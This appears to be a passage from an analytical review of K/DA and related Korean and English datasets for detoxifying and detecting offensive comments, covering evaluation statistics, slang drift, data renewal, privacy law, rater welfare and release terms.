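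Separate averages can also hide failures. Suppose a detoxifier deletes nearly everything from half of the comments and copies the other half unchanged. Its average offensiveness and consistency would both be middling, even though it produced no usable rewrites. The joint score J would be low because it multiplies the scores for each sentence before averaging.

J would be hard to use on ordinary comments, though. In Alimova and colleagues' version, the fluency part compares the output with a reference rewrite, and most collections of offensive comments don't include one. It would be simpler to set a limit for overall offensiveness and minimums for consistency and fluency, and report the share of rewrites that meet all three.

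### Results on three test sets

Jeon and colleagues had each model rewrite 100 comments from K/DA's test set, 100 from KOLD and 100 from BEEP. GPT-4 Turbo scored the rewrites from 1 to 5 on offensiveness, consistency and fluency. Lower is better for offensiveness, and higher is better for the other two.

| Test set | Measure | Original comments | Untuned model | Trained on K/DA | Trained on K-OMG | Trained on CADD |
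|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/DA | Offensiveness | 2.89 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| K/DA | Consistency | – | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 3.46 |
| K/DA | Fluency | 1.88 | 2.92 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| KOLD | Offensiveness | 2.54 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| KOLD | Consistency | – | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.03 | 2.86 |
| KOLD | Fluency | 1.72 | 2.31 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| BEEP | Offensiveness | 2.11 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
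| BEEP | Consistency | – | 3.16 | 3.47 | 2.86 | 2.93 |
| BEEP | Fluency | 1.59 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

On K/DA's own data, training lowered offensiveness from 1.68 to 1.15. The paper gives the second figure a standard error of 0.142, which must be a mistake. Scores between 1 and 5 that average 1.145 vary most when every score is either 1 or 5, and even then the standard error for 100 sentences is only about 0.075. Using that upper limit, the improvement is nearly four standard errors and is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the untuned model had already achieved about 70% of the total reduction.

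On KOLD, offensiveness fell by 0.135, from 1.741 to 1.606. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.112^2 + 0.096^2} \approx 0.148$$

so the improvement is smaller than one standard error. On BEEP, offensiveness rose by 0.10, which is also within one standard error. Averaged over the two outside test sets, the change is −0.02, with a standard error of 0.10. There is therefore no good evidence that training on K/DA made the model better at removing offence from real comments.

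The consistency results are more encouraging, with gains of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.32 on the three test sets. None of these gains is convincing alone, but their average is about 2.5 standard errors above zero. On real comments, the trained model probably removes about as much offence as the untuned one and keeps more of the content. This is a useful improvement, but the average consistency score on KOLD is still 3.1, so many rewrites keep only part of the content.

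Jeon and colleagues say that training on K/DA improved all five of their measures on KOLD, while training on K-OMG or CADD gave no statistically significant improvement over the untuned model. But K/DA's gains on KOLD aren't statistically significant either, since the largest, in fluency, is about 1.7 standard errors. The model trained on CADD, whose "pairs" are translated comments and replies, reduced offensiveness almost as much as the K/DA model on KOLD and slightly more on BEEP.

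A larger test would help. A difference of 0.135 would be two standard errors in a test of about 480 comments, and KOLD contains more than 20,000 offensive comments.

The paper's sample outputs are as mixed as the scores. One KOLD comment uses a pun that turns the name of Moon Jae-in, a former president, into "Moon 'Criminal'". The K/DA model changed this to "Mr. Moon" and kept the rest of the sentence, while the models trained on K-OMG and CADD left the pun in. But the K/DA model also rewrote a sarcastic comment about buying a "crappy car" and driving around like a loser as a wish to buy a car and "live the dream". In a BEEP comment, it replaced "filthy leftists" with "pitiful people", which is still an insult and no longer identifies its target.

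### Why the improvement doesn't carry over

Jeon and colleagues see a steady decline from K/DA's data to KOLD to BEEP and attribute it mainly to the narrow range of neutral sentences in K/DA. The difference between K/DA's own data and the two outside sets is about three standard errors, so it probably needs an explanation. KOLD and BEEP differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which may be due to chance.

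Jeon and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and there are several others. When Lee and colleagues reviewed the dataset by hand, they kept one offensive version of each acceptable neutral sentence and dropped very short sentences. This left 2,294 pairs, so the full 7,555 pairs cover far fewer subjects than you'd expect from their number. Many of the neutral sentences are everyday chat about subjects such as shopping or hiking, whereas BEEP's comments are about celebrities.

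One possible reason is that the outside comments left less room for improvement. BEEP's comments averaged only 2.11 for offensiveness before rewriting. Many comments in BEEP and KOLD are harmless, and the paper doesn't say whether the test samples excluded them. If half of the KOLD sample was harmless, an average improvement of 0.135 would mean about 0.27 on the comments that needed rewriting.

Another possible explanation is that some real comments have no content left to keep once the insults are removed. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, had native speakers rewrite toxic posts in five languages. The annotators could detoxify 1,103 of 3,521 posts in German (31%) and 1,007 of 2,328 in Hindi (43%). Every K/DA pair has a neutral answer, so the model gets no practice with comments that contain only insults.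 This could explain poor results on real comments even if the neutral sentences covered every subject.

Missing context seems less important. For *KOLD*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2022) collected comments on news articles and YouTube videos and kept the titles. Of the offensive comments about a group, 55% don't name the group, but the title often does. Giving their classifiers the title improved identification of the targeted group by 13.1 points, but detection of offensiveness by only 0.3 points. A detoxifier without the title may misidentify the target of a comment, but it can usually still detect that the comment is offensive.

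Errors in the neutral halves are also an unlikely cause. Lee and colleagues found neutral sentences that were already toxic or contained slang, and training on these could teach a model to write offensive answers. But the K/DA model's output on its own test set averaged 1.15, close to the minimum of 1, so the model can't have learned to do this often.

A more serious possibility is that the model learned to reverse GPT-4 Turbo's way of adding insults. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the offensive halves in both the training and test data, and it may use a few predictable patterns that real commenters don't follow. Pletenev and colleagues likewise found that English detoxifiers trained on generated insults did worse on human-written ones than a detoxifier trained on human data.

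The neutral sentences come from a collection organised by topic, so a developer could help separate these explanations by training on every topic except one, such as shopping, and then testing on K/DA's shopping pairs. If the improvement disappeared, the narrow range of subjects would be a good explanation. If the model did well on shopping but still failed on BEEP, the cause would more likely be a difference between generated and real comments.

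### The human preference test

Jeon and colleagues also asked their 15 native Korean speakers to compare the K/DA model's rewrites with those of the untuned model, the K-OMG model and the CADD model. The raters preferred the K/DA model overall, but each comparison used only 15 sentences.

Having 15 raters doesn't make up for having so few sentences, because all the raters may react the same way to one unusually good or bad rewrite. If a majority vote decided the winner for each sentence, with no ties, the K/DA model would have to win at least 12 of the 15 sentences for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Winning 11 would give a p-value of about 0.12.

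The raters also had to choose which rewrite better reduced offensiveness. That question favours a model that deletes too much. If raters were asked which rewrite a moderator should publish in place of the original, they would weigh content and fluency too.

### Perspective API is about to close

The fifth measure in Jeon and colleagues' tests was Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, which provides a useful check because it doesn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo. On K/DA's own test set, the Perspective score fell from 1.73 for the untuned model to 1.30 for the trained one, a difference of almost five standard errors. The improvement there is therefore not just a product of GPT-4 Turbo's biases as a scorer. On KOLD and BEEP, the Perspective scores showed no clear difference, which matches the other results. Perspective returns scores between 0 and 1, and Jeon and colleagues don't explain how they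 converted them to values above 1.

Other researchers will soon be unable to repeat this check. Jigsaw, the part of Google that runs Perspective, stopped handling requests for access in February 2026. As of early December 2026, existing users can still score text. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool.

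Perspective had problems even before the closure. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw retrained the model without telling users which version they were getting. When researchers rescored a standard set of English prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A detoxifier tested after such a change could look much better than one tested before it. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which makes it a poor main measure for K/DA.

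The released Perspective scores cover 5.9 million existing texts, so they can't be used to score a new detoxifier's output. A classifier that developers can download and keep unchanged would be a better replacement for Perspective. Developers should also save every rewrite so that they can later score old and new systems with the same tool.

### Generated data works better for detectors

*PersonaHate* provides stronger evidence that generated text can train a detector. Zhang and colleagues selected 67,452 of their generated texts, half of them hateful, and used them to train DeBERTa-v3, a small language model with 184 million parameters and no earlier training on hate speech. Its F1 score averaged 77.5 on four English benchmarks (71.3 on HateXplain, 78.8 on Davidson, 70.9 on MHS and 88.9 on HateBenchSet).

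The highest score, on HateBenchSet, is the least informative because language models also wrote that benchmark's texts. The last column below shows the average score on the other three benchmarks, which consist of real social-media posts.

| Detector | Average, four benchmarks | Average, three human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on PersonaHate | 77.5 | 73.7 |
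| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 78.6 | 75.2 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate-speech datasets | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 81.1 | 78.4 |

A score of 73.7 is still good for a small model trained without human-written examples of hate speech. The model also processes 520 texts a second on one graphics processor, about 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 in the same tests.

Training on PersonaHate seems less useful for a detector that already has good training data. It raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's average from 78.5 to 79.0, but the gain came mainly from HateBenchSet. On the three human-written benchmarks, its average fell from 77.1 to 76.3. LFTW-RoBERTa, another existing detector, gained 2.1 points, all from HateBenchSet. General-purpose models benefited more. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 68.2 to 75.9 on the human-written benchmarks.

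Little of this applies to detoxification. Training a detector only requires each text to have the right label, so a generated insult is useful even if it has drifted from its intended subject. In a detoxifier's training pair, the same drift teaches the model to change the meaning of what people said. Zhang and colleagues also removed posts labelled "offensive" but not hateful from their benchmarks, and much of K/DA's material would probably fall into that category. They studied English hate speech about identity groups and didn't test new slang.

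A detector trained this way could still be used in place of Perspective to check whether a detoxifier's rewrites remain offensive. Someone would first have to train a Korean version and compare its output with human labels. The detector would need other training data to recognise insults that aren't aimed at a group.

### Does retrieval help?

None of K/DA's detoxification results shows whether retrieving community posts helped. Training on matched pairs could by itself account for all the differences between the K/DA model and the untuned model. KOLD's comments date from March 2020 to March 2022 and BEEP's are older, so neither dataset can test whether a model handles slang that appeared later.

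The most direct test is to run the pipeline twice, with and without retrieved posts, and train a detoxifier on each set of pairs. Both versions should use the same neutral sentences, generator and filters, generate five candidates per sentence, and end with datasets of the same size. Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can give different results.

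A third version could put randomly chosen community posts in the prompt. If random posts helped as much as relevant ones, the benefit would come from showing the generator how people on the forum write, and the similarity search would be unnecessary.

The detoxifiers then need a suitable test set. A developer could stop adding to the text store on a certain date and collect offensive comments posted on the same forums afterwards. This prevents the generator from copying a test comment that was already in the store. Community members could then sort the comments into three groups:

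- comments whose slang is old enough for the language models to have learned it in training
- comments whose slang is too new for the models but appears in the store
- comments whose slang appeared only after the store closed

If retrieval works as intended, it should help most in the second group and make little difference in the first, because the models can already handle those words. An equal advantage in all three groups would suggest that retrieval improves the pairs in some other way, perhaps by making the insults more realistic. Results on the third group would show how quickly the data goes out of date.

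Members of the community should judge whether each rewrite removes the offence and keeps the content, since a model judge may not know the slang. If retrieval raised the share of good rewrites from 60% to 70%, the second group would need about 180 comments for that difference to be two standard errors. Finding these comments may take longer than judging them, because most new comments contain only old words.

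Another useful test would be to give an untuned model the retrieved posts when it rewrites a comment. If this worked as well as training on K/DA's pairs, a developer could keep up with new slang by updating the store of posts, without generating any offensive text. Each rewrite would be slower and more expensive, but this approach would avoid most of the problems with generated pairs.

Nobody appears to have published the comparison with and without retrieval or a test on comments newer than the store. Jeon and colleagues generated some candidates without retrieved posts, but they only ranked them for implicit offensiveness and didn't train a separate model on them. If they recorded how many retrieved posts were in the prompt for each pair, they could make a rough comparison by training one model on the existing pairs written without retrieval and another on an equal number written with it.

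## Renewing the data and deciding who may use it

Training pairs go out of date gradually. One way to detect this is to track the share of new offensive comments that contain slang found in none of the pairs. If a developer checks 400 comments each time, a rise from 5% to 10% is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

New slang is a reason to update the training data only if the detoxifier handles it badly. Suppose the detoxifier succeeds on 70% of ordinary comments but only 40% of the 10% of comments that contain new slang. The slang then lowers the overall success rate by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.40), or 3 percentage points. That may not justify retraining immediately, unless the new words are especially offensive.

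### Do detectors get worse over time?

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on detecting hate speech as language changes. The first experiment used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset. Most models' F1 scores fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on older meanings, such as "gammon" for ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

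There is a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts became rarer in the sample. One model, FLAN-T5-small, seems to have labelled every post harmless. If a share p of the posts really is harmless, such a model's F1 score on harmless posts is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Its scores of 67.1 in 2017 and 82.8 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 29%. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a detector flags, so its F1 score on hateful posts falls even if the detector works exactly as before.

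With these shares, it is possible to work out from the F1 scores how often each model was right. These are the results for the best model overall, GPT-4o, and for mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use as their example of decline:

| Model | Year | F1 on hateful posts | Hateful posts detected (calculated) | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2017 | 76.2 | 81% | 31% |
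| GPT-4o | 2022 | 60.3 | 81% | 36% |
| mT0-large | 2017 | 50.5 | 49% | 44% |
| mT0-large | 2022 | 38.1 | 49% | 44% |

Neither model missed more hate speech in 2022 than in 2017, and mT0-large hardly changed, so the experiment is poor evidence that these detectors aged. Most of the posts also weren't new to the models, since every known training cutoff is in September 2021 or later. A developer who tracks a detector or detoxifier over time should report missed insults and false alarms separately, or test on the same mix of posts each time.

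However, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, cite a 2020 study in which F1 scores fell by more than 10–15% when the test posts came from a much earlier or later period than the training data.

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* tested models on new words, using 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. The second sentence in each pair kept the meaning of the first but replaced one word with a term from 2020–2023, such as "doomscrolling", so a reliable detector should give both the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective API, which also had the highest F1 score, in 2.9%.

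Those rates are hard to interpret without a comparison, because swapping in a familiar synonym might also change some labels. Most of the new words were also not insults. Judging by the scores of the models that labelled everything harmless, only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 of the 341, were hateful. The experiment mainly shows that an unfamiliar word can change a detector's label, and provides little evidence about whether detectors recognise new slurs.

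### How well do fixed benchmarks predict the results?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four established hate-speech benchmarks with fixed contents. They compared these rankings with those from their two experiments using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, which suggests that a model's score on a fixed benchmark is a poor predictor of how well it copes with changing language.

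With only 20 models, all eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero, so there is no good evidence that models with better benchmark scores do worse on changing language. But the intervals for the yearly posts all end below 0.24, which makes a strong positive relationship unlikely. The benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.36 on average. However, a single correlation of that size among 20 models would have an interval of about −0.02 to 0.65, so this difference is also uncertain.

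The changing mix of posts also moves models that rarely flag anything up these rankings. It seems reasonable to use fixed benchmarks to check that a detector still handles old insults, and timestamped posts to check that it handles new ones.

### A renewal cycle

Jeon and colleagues present K/DA as a way to keep data current without relying on human labour, but they report only one round of collection and generation. A full renewal could go like this:

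1. Collect new comments from the same sites, with dates, and set aside the most recent for testing.
2. List words that are common in the new comments but missing from the text store, and ask community members which ones are insults and what they mean.
3. Add the other comments to the store and generate new candidates, retrieving several comments for each new word.
4. Filter the candidates, and read some of the rejected ones to check that the filters aren't discarding the new words.
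5. Train a detoxifier on the new pairs and the older ones together.
6. Compare it with the previous detoxifier on the comments set aside in step 1 and on a fixed set of older comments.

The list in step 2 misses old words with new meanings because they are already in the store. Sudden jumps in frequency will reveal some of them, but not an ordinary word that a forum only occasionally uses as an insult, so community members should also be able to suggest words.

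Most of the work is explaining words and checking rewrites, which people do. Generating the candidates is a small part. If about 30% of candidates pass both filters, as estimated earlier for K/DA, 500 new pairs require about 1,650 candidates, written from 330 neutral sentences. If only half that share pass when the slang is unfamiliar, the same 500 pairs require 3,300 candidates.

Older pairs matter because people keep using old insults. A model that continues training on only new pairs can get worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training takes so little compute that a developer can start again from the original model and train on all the pairs. If 500 new pairs were added to K/DA's 6,055 training pairs, they would make up about 8% of the total, or 14% if each new pair were used twice.

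A developer should delete an older pair only if its slang is no longer an insult.

### An update with 540 generated texts

Zhang and colleagues tested a small update of this kind for hate-speech detectors. They used a benchmark with six newer topics: hatred of Asian people, ageism, vaccines, masks, the riot at the US Capitol, and the war between Russia and Ukraine. They had models write texts on these topics using 200 of *PersonaHate*'s speaker profiles, and kept a balanced set of 540 labelled samples. They then trained three existing models on them.

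| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 76.7 | +15.7 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 61.1 | 72.7 | +11.6 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 63.2 | 69.9 | +6.7 |

The best score without this training was 69.8, from GPT-4o mini. An increase of 15.7 points from 540 texts is impressive, but some of it may come from the model learning how to label hate speech rather than learning about the topics. Llama 3.1 8B had also improved on ordinary benchmarks after training on the main *PersonaHate* dataset.

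The two RoBERTa models provide better evidence that the topics mattered, because they had already been trained on hate-speech data and gained little from the main dataset. A fairer test would be to train each model on 540 texts about older topics and compare the gains. It would also include retesting the updated models on the ordinary benchmarks to see whether their scores had dropped.

The experiment does not test slang that is new to the models. The events behind the topics date from about 2020 to 2022, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so both the generators and the detectors were probably trained on text about those events. The experiment shows that a small amount of targeted data can help a detector apply what it probably already learned in training.

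### Alternatives to retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it new information with each comment, or keep a list of offensive words. The methods have different costs:

| Method | What a new word requires | Cost per comment | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed pairs | A full round of collection, generation and training | Only running the model | Out of date between rounds |
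| Looking up terms | Posts or web pages that use or explain the word | A search and a longer prompt | May find nothing, or the wrong meaning |
| Looking up policies | A change to the written rules, if they don't already cover it | A search and a longer prompt | Gaps in the rules and side effects of changes |
| Word list | One new entry | Almost nothing | Flags harmless uses and misses new spellings |

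Looking up terms is the closest substitute for renewing the data. SeTox, described earlier, does this for detection, and a detoxifier could search a forum's recent posts in the same way. But a search works best once people have used a word often enough to make its meaning clear. People who want to protect an insult could also post false definitions that make it seem innocent, so a system that searches the open web needs some way to judge its sources.

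Looking up policy text is useful when the rules change rather than the vocabulary. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) describe a system that retrieves relevant parts of a written hate-speech policy and asks a model whether a post breaks them. They work for Contextual AI, which makes the system. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, the system had an F1 score of 98.8, compared with 99.6 for OpenAI's moderation tool when they counted only that tool's hate categories.

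They then added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters) to the policy's list of protected groups. On 1,380 new test cases about these groups, the system scored 97.2 without retraining. OpenAI's tool, without being given the new groups, scored 92.3 when they counted only its hate categories and 96.8 when they counted all its categories, so the practical advantage for finding abuse was small.

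The system has a clearer advantage when a developer wants to remove a rule. When Willats and colleagues took a group off the list, the system correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the posts about it. However, taking homeless people off the list also reduced detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 85%. After any change to the policy, developers therefore need to test the rules that were supposed to stay the same.

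These experiments used template sentences that named new targets but contained no new slang. A policy that protects furries won't help if the model can't recognize a forum's latest word for them. The system only classifies posts, so a moderator who wants them rewritten still needs a detoxifier.

### Can a word list keep itself up to date?

An adaptive lexicon is a list of offensive words that is updated as usage changes. For example, software can suggest adding words that have become common in posts that moderators remove. A person should approve the suggestions, because an inoffensive word, such as the name of a politician in the news, could also become common in removed posts.

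*HALTT* shows how much checking a careful list can need. Franzese and colleagues combined nine existing lists into 21,263 entries and looked for words with both ordinary and offensive meanings, such as "snowflake". They kept the 6,696 words with a suitable Wiktionary entry, then cut these to 2,503 by checking meanings and frequency. A language model, given each word's definitions but not the word, then selected 522. Further checks with a language model and by hand left 19.

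Franzese and colleagues built HALTT once, for research on how meanings change, so it isn't an adaptive lexicon. Its rules would also exclude most new slang, because a word had to appear at least four times in a collection of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964.

A list of single words doesn't distinguish between the meanings of "snowflake", so it will flag posts about the weather. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which keyword matching had false-positive rates as high as 76% when used to separate hate speech from other offensive language. A list is therefore better for choosing which posts a person should review than for deleting posts automatically.

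The methods work well together. A moderator can add a new word to a list on the day it appears and send matching posts to a person. Once there are enough examples, the system can retrieve them to help a model interpret the word. Words that stay in use can go into the next set of training pairs.

### The people who wrote the posts

Renewing the data means collecting people's comments repeatedly, often without their knowledge. Leaving out usernames helps, but a comment can contain a name or a story that identifies someone, and searching for an exact quotation may lead to the original post. K/DA releases generated sentences rather than the original comments. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the generator can copy wording from the comments in its prompt.

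The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data even when it is publicly visible. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft covers scraping by private organisations, including to collect data for fine-tuning an existing model. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

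The draft advises developers to consider synthetic data first, define precisely what they will collect, and leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated programs, or a CAPTCHA, which is meant to block them. It also recommends recording dates, replacing or removing identifying details where feasible, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. Dates also help with renewal, but early deletion conflicts with keeping a large store of old comments. One compromise would be to keep the generated pairs and delete older comments once their slang is well covered.

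Private developers often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis. They need a legitimate purpose, the personal data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Stricter rules apply to data that reveals sensitive information such as political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The EDPB's draft leaves some room for collecting such data incidentally, if the developer takes steps to prevent it. Someone who deliberately scrapes a page about a politician, as Jeon and colleagues did in Korea, would find it hard to argue that the collection was incidental.

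Korean guidance is broadly similar. According to KLRI, a legislation research institute, the Korean privacy regulator's July 2024 guide allows developers to rely on legitimate interests when they train AI on public personal data. The developers' interests must clearly outweigh those of the people whose data they use, and they must protect the data and people's rights. The regulator's August 2025 guide to generative AI includes the same legal basis, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development* reports that the regulator also warned that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even when the data is public.

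Korea's National Assembly has since passed an amendment that will let AI developers use lawfully collected personal data for a new purpose in some cases, such as when anonymised or pseudonymised data isn't enough. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), will oversee this reuse and describes the amendment in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The amendment passed on 20 August 2026 and takes effect six months after promulgation, so it can't apply before late February 2027. It covers only data that was collected lawfully, so it doesn't make unlawful scraping lawful.

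K/DA's sources were publicly accessible, but a site's rules may still forbid scraping. A developer should check those rules before every round, because they can change. Recording which comments were in the prompt for each pair also helps. If an author objects, the developer can then delete the comment and any pair that copied it, so that neither is used in the next training run.

### Strain on raters

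Most of the checks suggested so far require people to read abuse. Jeon and colleagues' 15 raters each judged nearly 300 items and earned the equivalent of the Korean minimum hourly wage. In describing the survey, Jeon and colleagues don't mention limits on exposure or support for the raters.

This burden recurs with each renewal. If a round finds 30 new slang terms, and three community members each read 20 real and 20 generated sentences per term, they must make 30 × 40 × 3 = 3,600 judgments. Checking only the ten most common terms would reduce the total to 1,200. Models can also do the first sorting, as in *PersonaHate*.

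The people best able to judge a slur are often the people it targets, so they may find the work especially unpleasant. Zhang and colleagues cite research that links exposure to online hate speech with more severe post-traumatic stress symptoms. This research doesn't show that a short rating task causes lasting harm, but it is a good reason to let raters skip categories, take breaks and stop without losing pay. The minimum wage also seems low for work that requires specialist knowledge and hours of reading insults.

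### Using the pairs in reverse

The same sentence pairs that train a model to remove offence can also train one to add it. Better filtering makes this risk worse. If the offensive sentences keep the original meaning and avoid obvious profanity, a model trained to write them could produce abuse that is hard for moderation tools to detect.

One argument for releasing such data anyway is that people can already generate it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models they used are publicly available, though they accept that combining the steps into a pipeline may add to the risk. People who want to insult others on a forum also already know its slang. The added danger is probably greatest for large automated campaigns, where someone wants thousands of different insults that sound like they come from a community the sender doesn't belong to.

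A working pipeline with a current text store stays useful longer than a fixed dataset, whose slang ages, so it makes sense to protect the store and the renewal system more carefully than an old set of pairs. Keeping the store private also protects the people who wrote the comments.

Zhang and colleagues released their code, the selected profiles and a representative subset of their training data. They promise responsible-use terms and say they won't provide an unrestricted tool for generating hate speech. Releasing only a subset of the data limits misuse somewhat, but makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

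### What K/DA's terms allow

Jeon and colleagues released K/DA under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial use with credit. Their release policy is stricter, limiting the data to research and forbidding its deployment in commercial applications or real-world systems. Read literally, the policy would prevent even a volunteer-run forum from using K/DA for moderation.

The policy isn't entirely consistent, because it also describes the data as intended for "applications in the public interest". The licence alone is broader than the policy, since it allows non-commercial uses other than research and lets people share copies. Someone who wants to use a K/DA-trained detoxifier on a real site should ask for written permission first.

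Jeon and colleagues say that they apply "strict access control policies" but don't explain who can get access or who decides. The paper links to the datasets and code on GitHub, and the project page has no licence, terms of use or request form. People can download files from a public GitHub repository without first accepting any terms. Unless there is a separate approval step, the access control would depend on users' good behaviour.

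Stronger controls are easy to set up. For example, the dataset *CoDA* is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where users must log in, share their contact information and agree to research-only use before they can download it. Users could still lie or pass on a copy, but the developers have a record of who downloaded the data and a way to reach them. The developers could then tell users when a newer version is available, or ask them to delete a pair if a comment's author objects.
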